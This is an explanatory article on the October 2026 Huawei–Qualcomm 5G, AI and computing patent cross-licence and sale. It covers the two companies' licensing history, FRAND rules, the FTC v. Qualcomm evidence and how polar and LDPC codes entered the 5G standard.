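# The Huawei–Qualcomm patent cross-licence of October 2026

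## What did Huawei and Qualcomm agree to?

On 5 October 2026, the Chinese technology company Huawei and the American chip designer Qualcomm announced a multi-year patent agreement. Each company licenses its patents to the other, in fields that include 5G, computing, artificial intelligence (AI) and networking. Qualcomm also buys some of Huawei's US patents.

Huawei's newswire announcement (2026) contains one paragraph of terms, followed by a statement from an executive of each company. Under those terms, the transaction "will close following receipt of the necessary regulatory approvals". The companies also said the agreement reflects their shared commitment to licensing practices consistent with "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) principles", a phrase from the field of technical standards.

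The cross-licence and the purchase differ in scope. The companies listed four fields for the cross-licence after the word "including", so it may cover others too. They said the purchased patents cover computing, AI, networking and "other technologies", but did not mention 5G. Qualcomm confirmed a day later that the patents it is buying are non-cellular, according to 央广网's *高通回应华为专利协议* (2026), a report by the business news outlet Yicai on China National Radio's website. Qualcomm therefore gets access to Huawei's 5G patents only through the licence.

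### The two companies

Huawei, based in Shenzhen, builds the equipment that mobile operators use to run their networks. It also sells phones, laptops, tablets, watches, data storage, cloud services, power equipment and systems for cars (Huawei, 2026). Since 2019, US trade restrictions have limited its ability to buy advanced chips and crucial software, as Reuters reported in The Business Times' *Huawei agrees to a multi-year patent licensing deal with Qualcomm*.

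Huawei told the press that it spent more than 1.8 trillion yuan on research from 2007 to the end of 2025. It said it then held over 165,000 patents in force worldwide, and that US authorities had granted it more than 30,000 in total. It also says it has more than 270 licence agreements with other technology companies. These figures appear in *华为与高通达成多年期专利许可协议 覆盖5G、计算、人工智能及网络领域* (2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网科技).

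Qualcomm, based in San Diego, is best known for the Snapdragon processors inside many Android phones. Qualcomm (2026) reported record revenue of $12.3 billion for the first quarter of its 2026 fiscal year and announced that it had bought the chip company Alphawave Semi to speed its move into data centres.

Qualcomm makes its money through QCT, which sells chips, and Qualcomm Technology Licensing (QTL), which collects royalties from companies that use Qualcomm's inventions, whether or not they buy its chips. The parent company, Qualcomm Incorporated, includes QTL and holds the vast majority of the patents, while a subsidiary, Qualcomm Technologies, Inc., runs the engineering and the chip business. Qualcomm has licensed patents to phone makers for over 30 years and counts more than 200 licence agreements for 5G. John Han, who spoke for Qualcomm on 5 October, runs QTL.

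### Patents, licences and standards

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention in one country for a limited time. It does not give the owner the right to make anything. The owner's product may depend on inventions that others have patented, and phones are an extreme case of this.

A small company that wants to sell a 5G phone has to follow the 5G standard, the shared technical specification that lets handsets and base stations from different makers work together. Many companies contributed inventions to that standard and patented them. A patent is a standard-essential patent (SEP) if nobody can follow the standard without using the invention it covers. In a simplified case where Huawei, Qualcomm and Nokia owned all the SEPs for 5G, the phone maker could not design around any of the three companies' patents. It would need a licence from each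 company and would usually pay a royalty for it. A licence gives permission to use an invention but does not transfer ownership of the patent.

Any one of those three owners could keep the phone off the market by refusing to license its patents. Standards bodies therefore ask companies that contribute technology to promise FRAND licences, so that every manufacturer can get one on equal terms, as Mediasat's *Huawei and Qualcomm sign multi-year 5G, AI and networking patent deal* (2026) explains.

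The promise does not set a price. On 1 May 2026 an English court and a Chinese court each ruled on the FRAND sum for a cross-licence between the phone makers Samsung and ZTE. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Competing Global FRAND Determinations* (2026), the English court set $392 million for five years, or about $78 million a year, and the Chinese court set $731 million for six years, or about $122 million a year.

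FRAND promises also apply only to standard-essential patents. If no standard requires a chip design or AI technique, its owner is generally free to refuse a licence or charge whatever licensees will pay. This limit matters here because much of what the announcement covers lies outside 5G. Mediasat reported that, according to both companies, the terms of the deal follow FRAND principles. The companies' own wording is looser. They described a commitment to a kind of licensing practice but did not say that any particular royalty in the deal is a FRAND rate.

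Suppose the phone maker then patents an invention that Nokia wants to use in its network equipment. Each company now needs the other's permission, so they sign a cross-licence. If the phone maker owes Nokia $10 million a year and Nokia owes it $4 million, the phone maker can simply pay Nokia the $6 million difference. An outsider who learns only of the $6 million cannot tell how the two companies valued each set of patents.

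Huawei's dealings with Qualcomm began in November 2001 with a one-way licence that let Huawei make network equipment using CDMA, the radio technology Qualcomm had pioneered, in return for royalties (Qualcomm, 2001). Their 2020 agreement included a cross-licence to certain Huawei patents, according to Belt and Road Portal's *Huawei, Qualcomm see room for synergy*. Huawei says the 2026 agreement is the first between them to cover 5G.

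The phone maker can also buy a patent outright, which lawyers call an assignment. An assignment transfers ownership, including the right to license the patent to others or sue them for infringing it. Qualcomm did not need an assignment merely to use Huawei's computing and AI inventions, since a licence would have been enough.

Patents are public documents, so anyone may read how a patented invention works. A patent licence lets the licensee use the invention without being sued for it. The licence does not include chips, software, trade secrets or help from the other side's engineers, which the parties would have to agree on separately.

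Qualcomm's dealings with Samsung show the separation. In July 2022 Qualcomm (2022) announced both that Qualcomm Incorporated had extended Samsung's patent licence and that Qualcomm Technologies, Inc. had agreed to expand its work with Samsung on Snapdragon chips for future Galaxy devices.

Huawei told the *South China Morning Post* that the deal involves no business cooperation beyond patent licensing. Tom's Hardware repeats the remark in *Qualcomm will pay Huawei to license its patents for the first time* and takes it to mean that there are no chip sales. TechNode's *Huawei and Qualcomm agree to cross-license patents covering 5G, AI and computing* (2026) also describes the arrangement as limited to patents. The joint text does not say this explicitly, but nothing in it points to a wider partnership.

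### How each company described the deal

Huawei and Qualcomm published the same text, except that each put its own executive's statement first, as TechSpot's *Qualcomm signs its first 5G patent deal with Huawei* (2026) pointed out. dpa-AFX's *Qualcomm, Huawei Sign Multi-Year Patent Deal Covering 5G, AI* (2026), which reports Qualcomm's release, follows that release's order and quotes Han before Huawei's Alan Fan.

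Fan, Huawei's chief intellectual property officer, began with his company's decades of research spending and its contributions to the 4G and 5G standards. He singled out polar codes, which 5G uses on its control channels so that the receiver can correct errors in the signal. He said the agreement "demonstrates the value of Huawei's innovations". At the end of the statement, he credited Qualcomm with "foundational contributions to modern communication technologies".

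Han began with Qualcomm's investment in the wireless technologies behind successive generations of mobile phones. He then presented the agreement as renewed recognition of Qualcomm's leadership in 5G and of "the success of Qualcomm's 5G SEP licensing program". He ended by also crediting Huawei for its innovation and intellectual property "in 5G and other technology fields".

The two accounts are compatible, since each side in a cross-licence acknowledges the other's patents. But Fan praised technology, while Han largely praised a licensing programme, the business of collecting royalties. Han's likely audience includes Qualcomm's investors and the other phone makers that pay QTL, who would find it useful to hear that a company with Huawei's patents has signed up too. Neither man mentioned the patent purchase, AI or computing, although the last two figure in both halves of the deal.

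The companies' accounts of the agreement differed more once they spoke to reporters separately. A Huawei spokesperson gave Bloomberg more detail, saying the agreement covers 5G devices, AI services, networks, and optical links that sit beside a processor or in the same package, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Qualcomm Licenses Patents on Huawei's LogicFolding Chip Tech* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Qualcomm was licensing the patents behind LogicFolding, Huawei's technique for stacking a chip's circuits in layers. Qualcomm said that assertions linking the agreement to LogicFolding were inaccurate, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, Qualcomm Ink Multi-Year Patent Deal Covering 5G, AI* (2026). The joint text mentions neither optics nor LogicFolding.

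### What the companies did not disclose

The companies published no price for the patents and no royalty rate for the licences, which is the largest gap in what is known about the deal. The widely circulated figure of $6.9 billion is Huawei's total for all its patent licence agreements, including this one, and 凤凰网科技 warned against reading it as the value of the Qualcomm deal.

The joint text also doesn't indicate which company pays the other on balance. Several outlets reported that Qualcomm is the net payer. Qualcomm told Yicai that the terms are confidential and that those reports are inaccurate.

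The companies described the duration only as "multi-year". They could have given an end date without revealing anything about price, as Qualcomm did in 2022 when it said that Samsung's licence would expire at the end of 2030. They also gave no start date, so it is unclear whether the licences cover products that either company sold before October 2026.

The companies did not say which patents, or how many, the cross-licence and the purchase cover. They also did not say whether Huawei keeps the right to use the inventions covered by the patents it is selling. Huawei would normally want that right, and the cross-licence may grant it. Some of these details could become public after the sale closes, because buyers of US patents usually record the transfer in a public register at the US Patent and Trademark Office.

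The announcement mentions "regulatory approvals" but names no regulator. TechNode reported that the approvals include a review under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the US law that requires companies to notify the antitrust authorities of certain large transactions before completing them. Asianet Newsable's *QCOM Gains Overnight After Patent Deal With China's Huawei* names the US Federal Trade Commission. The two reports probably describe the same review, since the commission is one of the two agencies that handle these notifications.

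It is also unclear which parts of the deal must wait for approval. The companies described both the cross-licence and the purchase in one sentence, then wrote in the next that "this transaction" will close after the approvals. Telecompaper's *Huawei agrees cross-licensing deal with Qualcomm, sells US patents* applies the condition to the sale of the patents, as does Tom's Hardware. Mediasat applies it to the whole deal. If only the sale needs approval, the cross-licence could already be in force; otherwise, neither part is. The companies' wording slightly favours Mediasat's reading because it doesn't separate the purchase from the rest, but a short press release is weak evidence of how the contract works.

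The companies gave no timetable for closing. On 8 October 2026, three days after the announcement, TechNode reported that the transaction was still subject to regulatory approvals.

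## How did the two companies deal over patents before 2026?

Huawei began paying Qualcomm for patent rights in the early 2000s. For years it also had to let Qualcomm use Huawei's patents for free. That arrangement weakened as Chinese and Korean regulators intervened and Huawei gained bargaining power.

Much of what the public knows about the early contracts comes from an antitrust trial in January 2019. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sued Qualcomm over how it licensed patents and sold modem chips, which connect a phone to the mobile network. Judge Lucy Koh ruled against Qualcomm. Her decision, *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Incorporated* (Koh, 2019), gives the dates and royalty rates of the Huawei contracts and quotes emails, meeting notes and testimony from both companies. An appeals court later reversed the decision because it disagreed with her about the law, but the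 contract terms she described are still good evidence.

### Chips and licences, 2001–2014

Huawei signed its CDMA licence for network equipment on 22 September 2001, about two months before Qualcomm announced it. A separate contract for Huawei to buy Qualcomm's modem chips took effect on 13 November.

Under the supply contract, Huawei bought chips but no rights to the intellectual property in them, so it also needed a patent licence. Normally, an authorised sale of a product ends the patent owner's right to charge later buyers of that product, a rule called patent exhaustion. The contract also let Qualcomm stop supplying chips if Huawei defaulted on its licence. Nanfen Yu, a senior Huawei lawyer, testified that Huawei asked to change that clause and that Qualcomm refused.

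In May 2003 Huawei took a ten-year licence from Qualcomm to make CDMA phones. Huawei agreed to buy all its CDMA chips for phones sold in China from Qualcomm, and in return paid a royalty of 2.65% on those phones. It owed 5–7% on phones with another supplier's chips and on phones sold outside China. On a $100 phone sold in China, using another supplier's chip would therefore have added $2.35 to $4.35 in royalties.

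The same contract gave Qualcomm a worldwide, irrevocable and royalty-free licence to use Huawei's intellectual property in modem chips. Yu testified that all of Qualcomm's patent licences with Huawei required free access to Huawei's standard-essential patents. Huawei could have charged other phone makers for those patents, she said, but was in effect letting Qualcomm and its chip customers use them for free.

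In July 2004 Huawei agreed to pay the 2003 rates on phones that used WCDMA, a 3G technology used worldwide. Two months later, Qualcomm employee Jing Wang wrote in an email that Huawei had signed because it hoped to develop phones quickly around a Qualcomm chip. Wang warned that Qualcomm could "lose a huge leverage" if Huawei switched to another supplier before signing a full agreement.

The CDMA phone licence came up for renewal in May 2013. Huawei wanted a lower rate, arguing that many essential CDMA patents had expired or would expire within three to five years. Eric Reifschneider, who then ran QTL, warned that Huawei would have trouble using Qualcomm's CDMA chips if the licence lapsed. Huawei renewed on 27 May, two days before the deadline. Yu testified that the company had no choice, because Qualcomm was essentially the only supplier of CDMA chips.

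Reifschneider also looked for a compromise that left the royalty rate unchanged. He wrote in his notes that Qualcomm had little flexibility on rates, given the "established value of our patent portfolio". He was willing to consider other exchanges of value, "such as a patent transfer" or a payment linked to chip purchases. Qualcomm had given a reason for protecting its rates in 2005, when its chief executive, Paul Jacobs, told Motorola that it was difficult to reduce one company's royalties because of the possible effect on other licences.

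In December 2014 the two companies signed a new phone licence. Huawei agreed to pay 5% on devices with WCDMA and 3.5% on devices with LTE, the 4G standard, up to a cap that the court kept confidential. Yu again said Huawei signed because its phone business needed Qualcomm's chips.

Qualcomm's own emails support Yu's account of how the company used its chip supply in negotiations, although Huawei had an interest in portraying these royalties as the result of pressure. The emails do not show whether the royalties were too high for the patents involved.

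### The Chinese settlement and the patent transfers

China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which was then responsible for antitrust, began investigating Qualcomm before the company signed its 2014 licence with Huawei. Qualcomm settled in February 2015 and agreed to pay a $975 million fine, according to Managing IP's *Qualcomm and Chinese regulators settle antimonopoly law charges*. The NDRC found that Qualcomm charged for expired patents, bundled essential patents with non-essential ones and attached unreasonable conditions to chip sales. It also objected to Qualcomm's demand that licensees let it use their patents for free.

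Under the settlement, Qualcomm had to offer its Chinese 3G and 4G standard-essential patents separately from its other patents. Koh wrote that the royalty on phones made and sold for use in China was 5% for models that supported several cellular standards and 3.5% for LTE-only models. Managing IP gives the lower rate as 4.5%, but Koh's figure is more reliable because she drew on trial testimony and a licence between Qualcomm and Lenovo.

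The percentages were the same as those in Huawei's December 2014 licence, but the royalties were lower because Qualcomm could apply them to only 65% of a phone's selling price. On a $300 phone, a 5% royalty would fall from $15 to $9.75, or 3.25% of the full price. Qualcomm later charged the same rates for licences to its essential patents alone, even for phones intended for use outside China.

According to a 2015 presentation to a committee of Qualcomm's board, the company avoided deeper cuts by contributing $150 million to the Chinese government.

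The settlement also improved Huawei's position as a patent owner. Qualcomm could still ask for a licence to a customer's patents, but had agreed to consider their value in negotiations.

In the following months, Huawei transferred hundreds of patents to Qualcomm, according to IAM Blog's *Huawei transferred hundreds of patents to Qualcomm in months after NDRC settlement*, which cited US Patent and Trademark Office records. Analysts in China later found dozens of former Huawei patents among the 2,240 patents and applications on Qualcomm's list of Chinese patents essential to cellular standards.

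It is unclear what Huawei received in return. The patents may have been part of a bargain over royalties. Reifschneider had suggested a patent transfer in 2013, when Qualcomm did not want to lower its rate, and the NDRC had now objected to free cross-licences. By buying patents, Qualcomm could have compensated Huawei without giving it a lower rate that other licensees might then demand too. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it.

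### The royalty dispute of 2017–2020

In June 2016 Huawei sent Qualcomm a proposal to renegotiate the new terms. Huawei argued that Qualcomm owned only around 10% of the patents that companies had declared essential to WCDMA and LTE, yet collected more than half of the industry's royalties. It also said that 80–90% of the royalties it paid on phones and other devices went to Qualcomm.

Huawei also objected that Qualcomm charged its 3G rates on 4G phones that could use 3G, although many 3G patents were expiring. Its other objection was that Qualcomm calculated royalties on the price of the whole phone, while chips implemented most of Qualcomm's essential patents.

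Huawei's patent count is weak evidence of what Qualcomm's patents were worth, because some patents are far more valuable than others. Huawei's claim about Qualcomm's share of royalties has better support. Koh found that QTL earned $7.7 billion in 2016, more than the combined licensing revenue of 12 other patent owners, including Ericsson and Nokia.

Huawei renewed its licence in 2013 because it feared losing its chip supply. In 2017 it began withholding royalties. Yu testified that Qualcomm kept supplying chips this time because decisions by the NDRC and the Korean antitrust authority prevented it from tying chip sales to patent licences. By 2018 Huawei's own chip division, HiSilicon, was also making modem chips.

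Yu also testified that Qualcomm had never given Huawei claim charts, which match the wording of a patent to the parts of a standard that use the invention. Nokia, Ericsson and Siemens had all provided them. Without these charts, it is harder for a licensee to check whether it needs the patents it is paying for. Yu said Huawei had not asked a court to set a FRAND rate, partly because it was still concerned about chip supply and partly because it already had licence agreements with Qualcomm.

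Koh accepted much of this evidence. On 21 May 2019 she ruled that Qualcomm had broken antitrust law, and she ordered it to change its licensing practices. In August 2020 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed her decision and cancelled the order. The FTC did not take the case to the Supreme Court, so the reversal stood.

By then, Huawei and Qualcomm had settled their own dispute. Huawei had made some interim payments during the negotiations. In July 2020 the companies signed a long-term agreement, and Huawei agreed to a catch-up payment of $1.8 billion (Weston, 2020, *Qualcomm and Huawei end licensing spat*), compared with the roughly $1 billion Qualcomm had earned in licensing revenue from all companies in the previous quarter. The $1.8 billion was a one-off payment after a long dispute, so it does not show how much Huawei owed in royalties each year.

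In the 2020 agreement, Huawei agreed to pay Qualcomm royalties even though US trade restrictions prevented it from buying Qualcomm's chips at the time. This suggests that Huawei valued a patent licence itself, or at least wanted to avoid a lawsuit.

### The gap of 2025–2026

The 2020 agreement had expired by early February 2025, according to Thurrott's *Qualcomm Revenues Jump 17 Percent to $11.7 Billion*. Times of San Diego (2025) reported that Qualcomm expected no growth in licensing sales that year after the agreement ended. Qualcomm had stopped selling chips to Huawei in 2024, after the US government revoked its export licence.

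On its earnings call of 5 February 2025, Qualcomm (2025) confirmed that it had left Huawei out of its revenue forecasts for the full fiscal year and for the current quarter, which had begun on 30 December 2024. The agreement therefore probably ended around the turn of the year, and Qualcomm probably stopped recording Huawei royalties then. The forecasts are only indirect evidence, and Qualcomm did not give an exact expiry date on the call.

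Alex Rogers, who ran QTL at the time, told analysts on the same call that the Huawei discussions were "still in play". He said Qualcomm had extended its agreements with essentially everyone else. Qualcomm had also finished negotiating with two large Chinese phone makers, which were due to sign after the Lunar New Year holiday.

The talks then continued for more than a year with little public sign of progress. On 30 April 2025, Qualcomm told an analyst who asked about them that it had no update (Qualcomm, 2025). On 5 November, Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, said the negotiations seemed to be dragging on. Qualcomm replied that they were still under way and it had nothing substantive to add (Qualcomm, 2025).

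Arcuri raised the subject again on 4 February 2026. He asked what the sticking point was and whether failing to sign Huawei might set a precedent for talks with Qualcomm's "big customer", probably Apple. Qualcomm would not discuss the sticking points because the negotiations were confidential (Qualcomm, 2026). Rogers said the two sets of negotiations were distinct and on different paths.

Neither executives nor analysts mentioned Huawei on Qualcomm's next two earnings calls, on 29 April and 29 July, which were the last before the deal (Qualcomm, 2026). Investors therefore had little warning of the announcement on 5 October, about 21 months after the old agreement had probably expired.

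### Was the 2026 deal a "first"?

The companies' earlier dealings contradict some press claims about the October 2026 agreement and do not settle others. Some reports described it as the first time Qualcomm had licensed, paid for or bought Huawei's patents. Tom's Hardware, for example, said in its headline that Qualcomm would pay to license them "for the first time".

Qualcomm received a royalty-free licence to Huawei patents in 2003, and Yu's testimony indicates that later agreements contained similar terms. Mediasat, citing the Chinese technology outlet MyDrivers, reported that the 2020 agreement also gave Qualcomm rights to some Huawei patents.

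Qualcomm had already acquired hundreds of Huawei patents after the 2015 settlement. It is not known whether it paid cash for them, so the 2026 deal could be its first cash purchase of Huawei patents. At least some of the earlier patents belonged to families essential to cellular standards, whereas Qualcomm says those it is buying now are non-cellular.

It is less clear whether Qualcomm had ever paid for a licence to Huawei's patents. The 2003 licence was royalty-free, but the financial terms of the 2020 cross-licence are not public. Qualcomm can also compensate another patent owner without sending it money. In 2015 it cut Sony's royalty rate to 3.5%, from 5% in their 2012 agreement. A Qualcomm lawyer testified that Sony received a discount because it had granted Qualcomm "a very robust cross-license". From 2018 Qualcomm gave Samsung a quarterly credit in exchange for its patents. Huawei might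 have received something similar in 2020.

Huawei's claim that the 2026 agreement is the first between the two companies to cover 5G is the best supported. The contracts Koh described covered earlier technologies and predated commercial 5G. It is less clear whether the 2020 agreement covered 5G, because Huawei was already selling 5G phones when it signed. Qualcomm's chief executive at the time, Steve Mollenkopf, said the agreement meant Qualcomm had multi-year licences with every major phone maker, but the remark Weston quoted did not mention 5G. The evidence is consistent with Huawei's claim, but without the text of the 2020 agreement, the claim still depends largely on Huawei's word.

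## Why do both companies need each other's 5G patents?

Qualcomm's modem chips and Huawei's phones and base stations all follow the 5G standard, and each company owns standard-essential patents that the other's products need. Error correction, one small part of the standard, is an example of how this came about.

Radio signals pick up noise between a phone and a base station, the fixed equipment that connects phones to the network, so some bits arrive wrong or not at all. The transmitter adds extra bits according to a rule called an error-correcting code, and the receiver uses them to correct the errors. Both ends have to use the same code, so 3GPP, the body in which companies jointly write cellular standards, has to choose one for everyone.

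### How 5G ended up with two codes

3G and 4G used turbo codes extensively. For 5G, 3GPP switched to LDPC codes for user data and polar codes for most control messages, according to ABI Research's *5G NR Coding Schemes* (2022). These short control messages tell a phone, among other things, when and on which frequencies its data will arrive, so the phone must decode them to find its data.

LDPC stands for low-density parity-check. In a parity check, the transmitter adds a bit that makes the number of ones in a group even. For the bits 1, 0, 1, it adds a 0. If the third bit goes missing, the receiver can calculate that it was a 1. An LDPC code has many such checks, each covering only a few bits, and every repaired bit can help repair others. A chip can run many checks at once, so LDPC codes suit large amounts of data.

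Companies disagreed throughout 2016 about which channel code to use. In August, Qualcomm, Samsung, Nokia and Intel backed LDPC for data, while Huawei, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone backed polar codes. At the next meeting, in Lisbon in October, Samsung submitted an LDPC proposal, and Ericsson, Intel, Qualcomm and MediaTek submitted a joint paper on the basics of LDPC design (3GPP, 2016). By then ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo and MediaTek, which had supported LDPC in August, had also signed Huawei's proposal for polar codes.

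Supporters of polar codes reported that, for blocks of 80 to 1,000 bits, the codes needed up to 1 decibel less signal strength than LDPC codes, or about 20% less power, for the same error rate. LDPC's supporters replied that commercial chips already used their code at several gigabits per second, while no product on sale used polar codes. Ericsson, LG, Orange, NEC and Sony wanted LDPC alongside the older turbo codes. In AccelerComm's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), which they co-signed, they warned of "significant risk" in implementing polar codes.

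In Lisbon, 3GPP chose LDPC for large blocks of data and put off the decision on small ones. At a November meeting in Nevada, it settled on polar codes for control messages and LDPC for user data. Caixin's *China Finds Place at Global Tech Table with 5G Win* (2016) described polar codes as a China-backed technology. That is broadly right, but support did not follow national lines. Lenovo, a Chinese company, supported LDPC in Lisbon, and Deutsche Telekom supported polar codes.

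The split makes technical sense, since polar codes did best on short messages and LDPC had a track record at high speeds. It also gave both camps something. *Design of Polar Codes in 5G New Radio* (Bioglio, Condo and Land, 2018) says that the details of a standard are often the result of a "quid pro quo" among competing companies. Because of the split, every 5G phone and base station has to implement both codes.

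### How polar codes work

Suppose a channel loses half of all bits at random, and the receiver can tell which ones are missing. The transmitter has two bits to send, A and B. It first sends their sum, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. Then it sends B.

The receiver works out A first, which takes both transmissions because it has to compare the sum with B. Both arrive with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it fails to recover A with probability 0.75.

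The receiver then works out B, already knowing A. Either transmission is enough, since the second is B itself and the first gives B when combined with A. The receiver fails only if both are lost, which has a probability of 0.25. In effect, A travelled over a worse channel than the original and B over a better one.

The same step can be repeated on the new channels. Combining two copies of a channel with loss *e* gives one channel with loss 2*e* − *e*² and one with loss *e*².

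| Combining steps | Loss on each resulting channel |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.9375, 0.5625, 0.4375, 0.0625 |

The average loss stays at 0.5 in every row because combining only moves losses from some channels to others. The transmitter puts its data on the good channels and sends a fixed value, usually 0, on the bad ones. The receiver knows the fixed values in advance, so it doesn't matter that they are often lost. In the first step, for example, A would be a fixed 0 and B would carry the data.

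After two steps only one channel in four is good, but the gap between good and bad channels widens with each further step. Erdal Arıkan, a professor at Bilkent University in Ankara, invented the method and proved in *Channel polarization* (2008) that almost all the channels eventually become either nearly perfect or nearly useless. On a channel that loses half its bits, the nearly perfect share approaches one half, which is the best any code could achieve because only half of the transmitted bits arrive.

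### What Huawei and others added

Fan singled out polar codes in Huawei's statement of October 2026. Huawei developed this technique but did not invent it. A company can't patent an idea that someone else has already published, but it can patent new methods that make the idea practical. Arıkan's theory of polar codes left many such methods to be developed.

A transmitter has to know which channels are reliable, and this depends on message length and signal quality. Working it out for every message would take too long, so 3GPP settled on a single list that ranks 1,024 channels by reliability and also works for shorter codes. Bioglio and colleagues call the list a breakthrough and probably the most lasting legacy of the standardisation work.

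Arıkan's original decoder also performed poorly on messages of practical length, because it decided each bit once and never revised it. Later decoders keep several candidate messages and use a checksum to help pick the right one. Companies used a version with eight candidates as the baseline when they compared codes for 5G. The basic method only produces codes whose length is a power of two, so 3GPP added rules for leaving out or repeating bits to fit other lengths.

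According to Clarke's *Huawei honours Turkish professor for 5G polar codes*, Huawei recognised the potential of polar codes in 2010. Shortly before the Lisbon meeting, Huawei (2016) announced that it had reached a download speed of 27 gigabits per second with polar codes in a field trial. The trial showed that the codes could work in a very fast system, but the speed does not measure the codes' contribution because the trial used millimetre-wave frequencies, which offer wide bands.

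Huawei and its chip division HiSilicon also submitted work to 3GPP on a version of polar codes with parity checks among the data bits. 3GPP adopted a simple form of these checks, which suggests part of Huawei's design went into the standard. When Huawei (2018) gave Arıkan a special award for inventing polar codes, it also honoured more than 100 of its own scientists and engineers who worked on standards and basic research.

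Like Huawei, UC San Diego holds patent rights in this area, through a US patent on polar coding issued in November 2016. It has licensed the patent to Samsung non-exclusively, so it can license other companies too. A phone maker could therefore need permission from several owners to use a single code.

Part of Qualcomm's strength is in another part of the radio link, OFDM, which 5G and 4G both use to send data over many narrow frequencies at once. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, and Ericsson Leading Patent Race* (2026) traces Qualcomm's position in OFDM to its 2006 purchase of the specialist company Flarion for roughly $600 million. 5G requires Huawei's phones and base stations to use OFDM and Qualcomm's modems to decode polar codes.

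LDPC and polar codes may also be used in 6G. 3GPP has begun to study 6G with these codes as the starting point for error correction, according to its *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026). Huawei and Qualcomm have not said whether their agreement extends to 6G.

### Who owns the most 5G patents?

Huawei and Qualcomm usually take the first two places in rankings of 5G patent owners, but the order depends on the measure. LexisNexis (2026), a data company, named Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung and Ericsson as the overall leaders. *Latest Patently rankings* (2026), an article on the patent news site ip fray, reports that Patently, another data company, also ranked Huawei first and Qualcomm second in cellular patents.

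LexisNexis counts patents in families, which are groups of patents on the same invention in different countries. Huawei has the most active and granted families declared to 5G by their owners, and it made the most substantive technical submissions to 3GPP. Qualcomm leads on LexisNexis's value index, which weights patents by how often later patents cite them and how many countries they cover. These results come from MLex (2026), a regulatory news service owned by a division of LexisNexis.

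| Measure in 2026 | Huawei | Qualcomm | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patently's count of cellular patents | 1st | 2nd | ip fray |
| LexisNexis's value index | 2nd | 1st | MLex |
| LexisNexis's count for Release 15, the first version of 5G | 1st | 2nd | IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog |
| LexisNexis's count for Release 18, the start of 5G-Advanced | 6th | Below 8th | IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog |

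LG leads the Release 18 count, ahead of the South Korean research institute ETRI. This ranking may change considerably, because it counts only granted patents and many applications for recent inventions are probably still pending. It does suggest that neither Huawei nor Qualcomm is certain to keep its lead in later versions of the standard.

All these counts start from companies' own declarations. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) requires its members to declare in good time any patents that might be essential (Patently, 2026). A company may have to do so before 3GPP has settled the standard, and ETSI doesn't check whether the patents turn out to be essential. If a company declared a patent on a method of ranking polar-code channels and 3GPP then chose a different method, the patent would still appear in ETSI's database, even though no phone used the invention.

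Companies had declared more than 87,000 published patent families to 5G by the end of 2024, according to Patently's *The world's leading 5G patent owners* (2025). Patently acknowledges that not all of them are essential and that analysts' rankings vary considerably. Ericsson ranked fifth in that year's count, but says it comes first, with a share of 17.6–20.1%, once analysts filter out non-essential patents. Ericsson has an interest in that result, but the difference shows how much rankings depend on the filter.

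Poor data in ETSI's database can also make some portfolios look too small, according to LexisNexis findings summarised in ip fray's *Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, Ericsson continue to dominate $15 billion 5G licensing market*. To reduce such errors, LexisNexis compared the declarations with the internal records of 35 companies. This gives a better count of what companies declared, but it doesn't test whether each patent is essential.

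Even essential patents vary in value, because one can cover a feature that every phone uses constantly and another an option that few networks switch on. LexisNexis's value index is meant to account for such differences, but citations and country coverage are only rough signs of what a licensee would pay. Income is a separate measure. Huawei earned about $630 million from patent licences in 2024, and QTL earned about $5.6 billion in its 2024 fiscal year.

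The rankings are therefore good evidence that both companies hold large 5G portfolios and would struggle to avoid each other's patents, but they are much weaker evidence of which portfolio is worth more.

### Chips, phones and patent exhaustion

A 5G patent can apply to a modem chip, to the phone that contains it, or to both, so its owner can choose whom to charge. Owners of cellular patents have traditionally licensed the makers of finished products, and Huawei has usually charged phone makers. A licence covering Qualcomm's chips could reduce what Huawei collects from phone makers because of patent exhaustion.

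Suppose Huawei charges a phone maker $1 a phone to use its patents. The phone maker sells 100 million phones a year, half of them with Qualcomm chips, so it pays Huawei $100 million a year. If Huawei then licenses Qualcomm to make and sell chips that use the same patents, it can't charge the phone maker again for the inventions in the chips it buys from Qualcomm, because Huawei has already authorised their sale. Huawei could lose up to $50 million a year from this one customer, so it would want Qualcomm to make up the loss.

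The actual loss would probably be smaller. Phone makers might still need a licence for patents on things that a chip doesn't do by itself, such as the way a complete phone works with a base station. The rules also differ between countries, and a patent owner can try to limit the agreement, for example by promising not to sue the chip maker while reserving its claims against phone makers. Lawyers call a licence "exhaustive" if the chip maker's customers need no further licence for the same patents. According to Yu's testimony, Huawei's royalty-free licence to Qualcomm in 2003 had much the same effect.

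### Huawei's dispute with MediaTek

In July 2024, Huawei sued MediaTek, a Taiwanese company that competes with Qualcomm in phone chips. MediaTek confirmed the suit, which Huawei filed in a Chinese court (Sbeglia Nin, 2024, *Huawei goes after MediaTek in patent lawsuit*). Neither company named the patents. A person familiar with the dispute said MediaTek thought Huawei's price was too high (Yicai Global, *Huawei, MediaTek Have Yet to Resolve Patent Dispute, Insider Says*).

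Explanations for why Huawei sued the chip maker MediaTek are speculative. Gizmochina's *MediaTek countersues Huawei in patent dispute after being sued in China* (2024) cites a Chinese outlet's theory that Huawei wanted to shift royalties from phone makers, including itself, to chip makers such as MediaTek and Qualcomm. An anonymous lawyer pointed instead to the rivalry between Huawei and MediaTek, which both make 5G chips.

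MediaTek was once among the strongest supporters of exhaustive licences for chips, including at the time of the FTC's 2019 trial against Qualcomm. It took the opposite position against Huawei, according to ip fray's *MediaTek settles with Huawei after customs seizure of chips* (2025). A chip maker's view of licensing at the chip level seems to depend partly on who would have to pay.

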